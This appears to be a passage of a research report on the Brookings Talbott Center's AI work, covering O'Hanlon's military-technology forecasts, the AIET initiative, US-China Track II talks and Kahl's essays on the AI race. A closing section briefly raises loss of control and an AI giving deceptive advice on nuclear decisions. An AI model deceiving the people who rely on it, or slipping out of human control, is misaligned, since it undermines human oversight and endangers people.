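O'Hanlon assessed those predictions in September 2018 in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020*. He wrote that he had expected the great improvement in computers but not the weaknesses it would create in cyberspace. He thought those weaknesses might be the most important development of the period. He had also underrated robotics; by 2018 the Pentagon had about 20,000 unmanned vehicles.

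The same month, O'Hanlon (2018), in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040*, looked another 20 years ahead. He kept the 29 categories and added ten, including one for AI and big data. He then sorted the technologies by how much he expected them to improve:

- **Moderate:** performance rises by a few percent, or 20% or so at most.
- **High:** performance rises by roughly 50% to 100%.
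- **Revolutionary:** the technology can do important battlefield tasks that armed forces can't even attempt today.

O'Hanlon thought major breakthroughs in AI were likely by 2040. He expected software to combine data from many satellites and other sensors, so that an enemy would gain less by destroying any one of them. He also expected robots to carry supplies, clear mines, search for submarines and attack in swarms. A swarm might destroy parked aircraft or help shield Seoul from North Korean artillery. Small drones with a range of about a kilometer already cost hundreds of dollars, so many countries could afford them.

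He also predicted that armed forces would let some robots decide when to use force, because waiting for a person to decide would often be too slow. He called for careful legal and ethical oversight but doubted that countries could agree on limits, since Russia was likely to object. He thought that China or Russia, rather than the United States, might soon lead in AI and therefore in fighting robots.

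O'Hanlon's method covers dull technologies as well as exciting ones, which makes it harder to exaggerate the overall pace of change. But it suits AI less well than a technology such as sonar, because AI was one of 39 categories even though it could speed up research in many of the others. O'Hanlon also admitted that scientific progress is easier to predict than what large military organizations will do with it.

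O'Hanlon has reused this forecast more than he has revised it. He published a shorter version in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* (O'Hanlon, 2020), and a later Brookings policy brief, *Military innovation and technological change*, drew largely on the original. He also used the same analysis in his 2021 textbook, *Defense 101*.

Recent wars have borne out part of O'Hanlon's prediction. The US military used AI to help plan its war on Iran, in which it struck more than 13,000 targets, according to the Foreign Policy article *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). AI tools combined intelligence, helped rank targets and put together strike plans. This fits his prediction about sensor data, and it came early in his 20-year period. His doubts about American leadership also look reasonable. An article in Foreign Affairs (2026) warned that the United States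 would not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons.

O'Hanlon is still more cautious than many technologists. According to Laird (2026), in *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force*, he described a "close fight revolution" in a summer 2026 podcast on the wars in Ukraine and Iran, but saw limits to how far drones could replace maneuver warfare, in which troops move to gain an advantage over the enemy. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called AI and drones "the largest revolution in military affairs in history" in Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*. Schmidt knows the technology well but has a commercial interest in it, since he has founded companies that develop battlefield drones.

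### AIET and the center

Brookings founded AIET in 2018 to improve the rules, standards and institutions that control how people develop and use new technologies. AllSides' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative* (2020), a copy of the initiative's description of itself, says that Brookings wanted the first policies on these technologies to reflect values such as security, transparency, fairness and inclusion because nobody yet knew much about what the technologies could do.

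One of AIET's early directors, Chris Meserole, was also a fellow in the Foreign Policy program, according to Lawfare's *Chris Meserole*. Its current director, Elham Tabassi, is instead a senior fellow in the Global Economy and Development program. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment on 30 January 2025, and she was due to start on 10 March. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and was chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where she was lead author of the AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide to finding and reducing the dangers of AI systems.

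Tabassi's experience fits AIET's current work. Brookings' *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology* stresses the lack of standard ways to test and monitor AI systems and argues that "we cannot govern what we cannot measure". The initiative also studies AI's effects on jobs and growth, and how countries can make their rules compatible. On 16 October 2026, for example, Tabassi and four co-authors published an article on how countries evaluate AI models.

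The Talbott Center's work on AI starts from concerns about war and rivalry between states. Its scholars ask how AI will change combat, whether it could set off an unwanted conflict, and whether China will overtake the United States. They may worry even about an AI system that works as its makers intended, because an enemy could have it too.

The Talbott Center and AIET overlap. Brookings lists the Talbott Center among seven centers "deeply engaged" in AI research. On 11 March 2026, AIET held an event with Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona. Tabassi interviewed him, and Thomas Wright then joined a panel as a senior fellow of the Talbott Center, according to Brookings' *A Conversation with Sen. Mark Kelly* (2026). Six months later, Wright and Tabassi wrote "Can we slow down AI without losing to China?" with Kyle Chan of Brookings' China center.

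### The talks with Tsinghua

Since October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have held private talks on AI and national security. The talks are a Track II dialogue, meaning that the participants are scholars and former officials, who can try out ideas without committing their governments.

Meserole helped start the talks. He explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that people in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, while the two countries had little trust in each other and few ways to discuss it. He feared that each side would misread the other and build up its forces in response. He noted that rules on nuclear weapons had begun with agreements between two powers and then spread.

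Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University says Brookings first raised the idea of the talks in July 2019, at a conference Tsinghua hosted. The first round took place three months later. The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, have paid for the talks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | First round of the unofficial talks |
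| 18 February 2024 | Ninth round, in Munich |
| May 2024 | First official US-China meeting on AI, in Geneva |
| August 2024 | The two teams publish a glossary |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi endorse human control of nuclear weapons |
| January 2025 | Unofficial talks have reached 11 rounds |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi agree to start a new official dialogue |
| June 2026 | Unofficial talks have reached 14 rounds |

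The experts discussed how AI weapons identify targets, what data developers train them on, and whether they can comply with international law. Kahl and Ryan Hass, who directs the China center, set out the results in *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024). Both teams accepted that forces using AI weapons must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight, and that only humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

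In the published glossary, the teams gave parallel definitions rather than shared ones, based on their governments' official definitions, so that each side could see what the other meant. The first six terms included "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". This groundwork is useful because a promise to limit autonomous weapons means little if the two sides use the term for different things. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count three reports on terminology from each side.

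The talks may have helped bring about China's public agreement in 2024 to human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl pointed out that the experts had agreed on this principle before Biden and Xi endorsed it, though the timing alone does not show that the experts caused the presidents' agreement. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own weapons in 2022, while Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon, so the new element in 2024 was China's agreement.

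The agreement also leaves much unresolved. Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua scholar, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to examine the decision process step by step to find the dangerous uses. He also notes that each country would struggle to check whether the other was keeping its word. Xiao said in 2025 that tension between the countries had made progress difficult and limited.

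The official talks have been less successful. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass called the 2024 meeting "shambolic" and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations. Xiao pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that more than two years then passed without another meeting.

The Talbott Center has played a limited part in the talks, which the Foreign Policy program runs. Kahl led the American delegation from about 2023, and Brookings introduced him as a Talbott Center scholar when he opened a public event on the talks in January 2025. But in the summer of 2026, the China center represented the talks publicly, through Hass and R. David Edelman, a technology scholar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with a part-time post at the center.

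### Kahl on the race with China

Kahl has also written three essays on AI for the journal Foreign Affairs, in which he moves away from the idea of a single race. In *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, from around the start of Trump's second term, he urged Trump to build on Biden's policies to stay ahead of China. He took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks.

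By July 2025 he had concluded that being first to AGI would not be enough. He and Jim Mitre summarized their essay "The Real AI Race" in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They wrote that the United States and China were in at least five races, including races to bring AI into their armed forces, use it throughout their economies and supply it to the rest of the world. A country with the best model could still lose if its armed forces and companies were slow to adopt it.

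*The Myth of the AI Race* (12 January 2026) goes further and predicts that neither country will win outright. Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which each leads in different areas. American companies have the best models and control about 70% of the world's computing power for AI, against about 10% for Chinese companies. But the best Chinese models are already almost as good for many everyday tasks, and China could lead in putting AI into robots and factories and in selling cheaper models abroad.

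Kahl thinks the Trump administration has made this split more likely. In December 2025 Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Kahl concludes that the United States should prepare for a long competition while working with China on the dangers both countries face.

One objection is that Kahl puts too much weight on computing power, which he calls America's most important advantage. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened limits on chip exports. If China can catch up with far fewer chips, the American lead may not last. But companies also need chips to serve their customers, so the United States could keep an advantage in selling AI services after losing its lead in models. The objection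 weakens the case for export limits more than it weakens Kahl's prediction of divided leadership.

Kahl's own first essay raises a harder problem for his prediction of two lasting AI powers. He wrote that AGI might amount to millions of brilliant minds working without rest. If so, the first country to build it might use it to speed up its research and pull ahead in robots and factories as well. His prediction depends on the second country catching up before that happens. Asia Society supports him on this point, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

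Other critics object to any talk of a race. In May 2026, writers in Lawfare argued against the idea of an AI race that the country must win at all costs, and showed how lobbyists had used that idea to oppose state regulation. Kahl does not want to win at all costs, but dividing one race into five may encourage officials to treat every part of AI as a contest.

### How much of the center's work is about AI?

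AI probably accounts for a small share of the center's output, but the exact share is unknown because Brookings does not break down the center's publications by subject. None of the center's standing projects is about AI, and none of the five resident scholars listed in January 2026 is mainly an AI specialist. Kahl, who has written the most on AI, is a nonresident fellow and works mainly at Stanford University.

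The center also seems to produce little of Brookings' work on AI. Of the six articles from 18–22 September and 12–16 October 2026 listed on Brookings' AI pages, only one, by Wright, Tabassi and Chan, had an author known to belong to the center. Six articles are too few for a reliable percentage.

AI has had a larger place at some of the center's public events. In October 2024, O'Hanlon hosted the Knight Forum on Geopolitics, presumably named after Phil Knight, the center's donor. The keynote guests were Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, and Joseph Dunford, a retired Marine general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AI was one of several subjects at the forum. Brookings listed it with disinformation, climate change, and food shortages as "nontraditional" dangers that the United States had to manage while also responding to wars.

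### Loss of control

The center has written mainly about military uses of AI, competition with China and the risk of accidental war. None of its known publications is mainly about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, or about alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

Human control of nuclear weapons is a related but narrower subject. The rule Biden and Xi endorsed leaves the final decision to a person, but that person may rely on AI for warnings and advice. If the AI is wrong or deceptive, the rule alone gives little protection.

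The talks with Tsinghua may also have covered loss of control over AI. Xiao wrote in 2026 that unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts had discussed it, but she was describing several dialogues and did not say which ones. In their public discussion that July, Hass and Edelman focused on cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, argued in September 2026 that the official talks should address loss of control directly.

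Other Brookings scholars have discussed the subject openly. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, including human extinction, but gives priority to more immediate harms. Among Talbott Center scholars, Wright has come closest to doing so, in his September 2026 article with Tabassi and Chan. Slowing AI down is often proposed as a way to gain time to make it safe, but the question in their title is whether the United States could slow down without losing to China.
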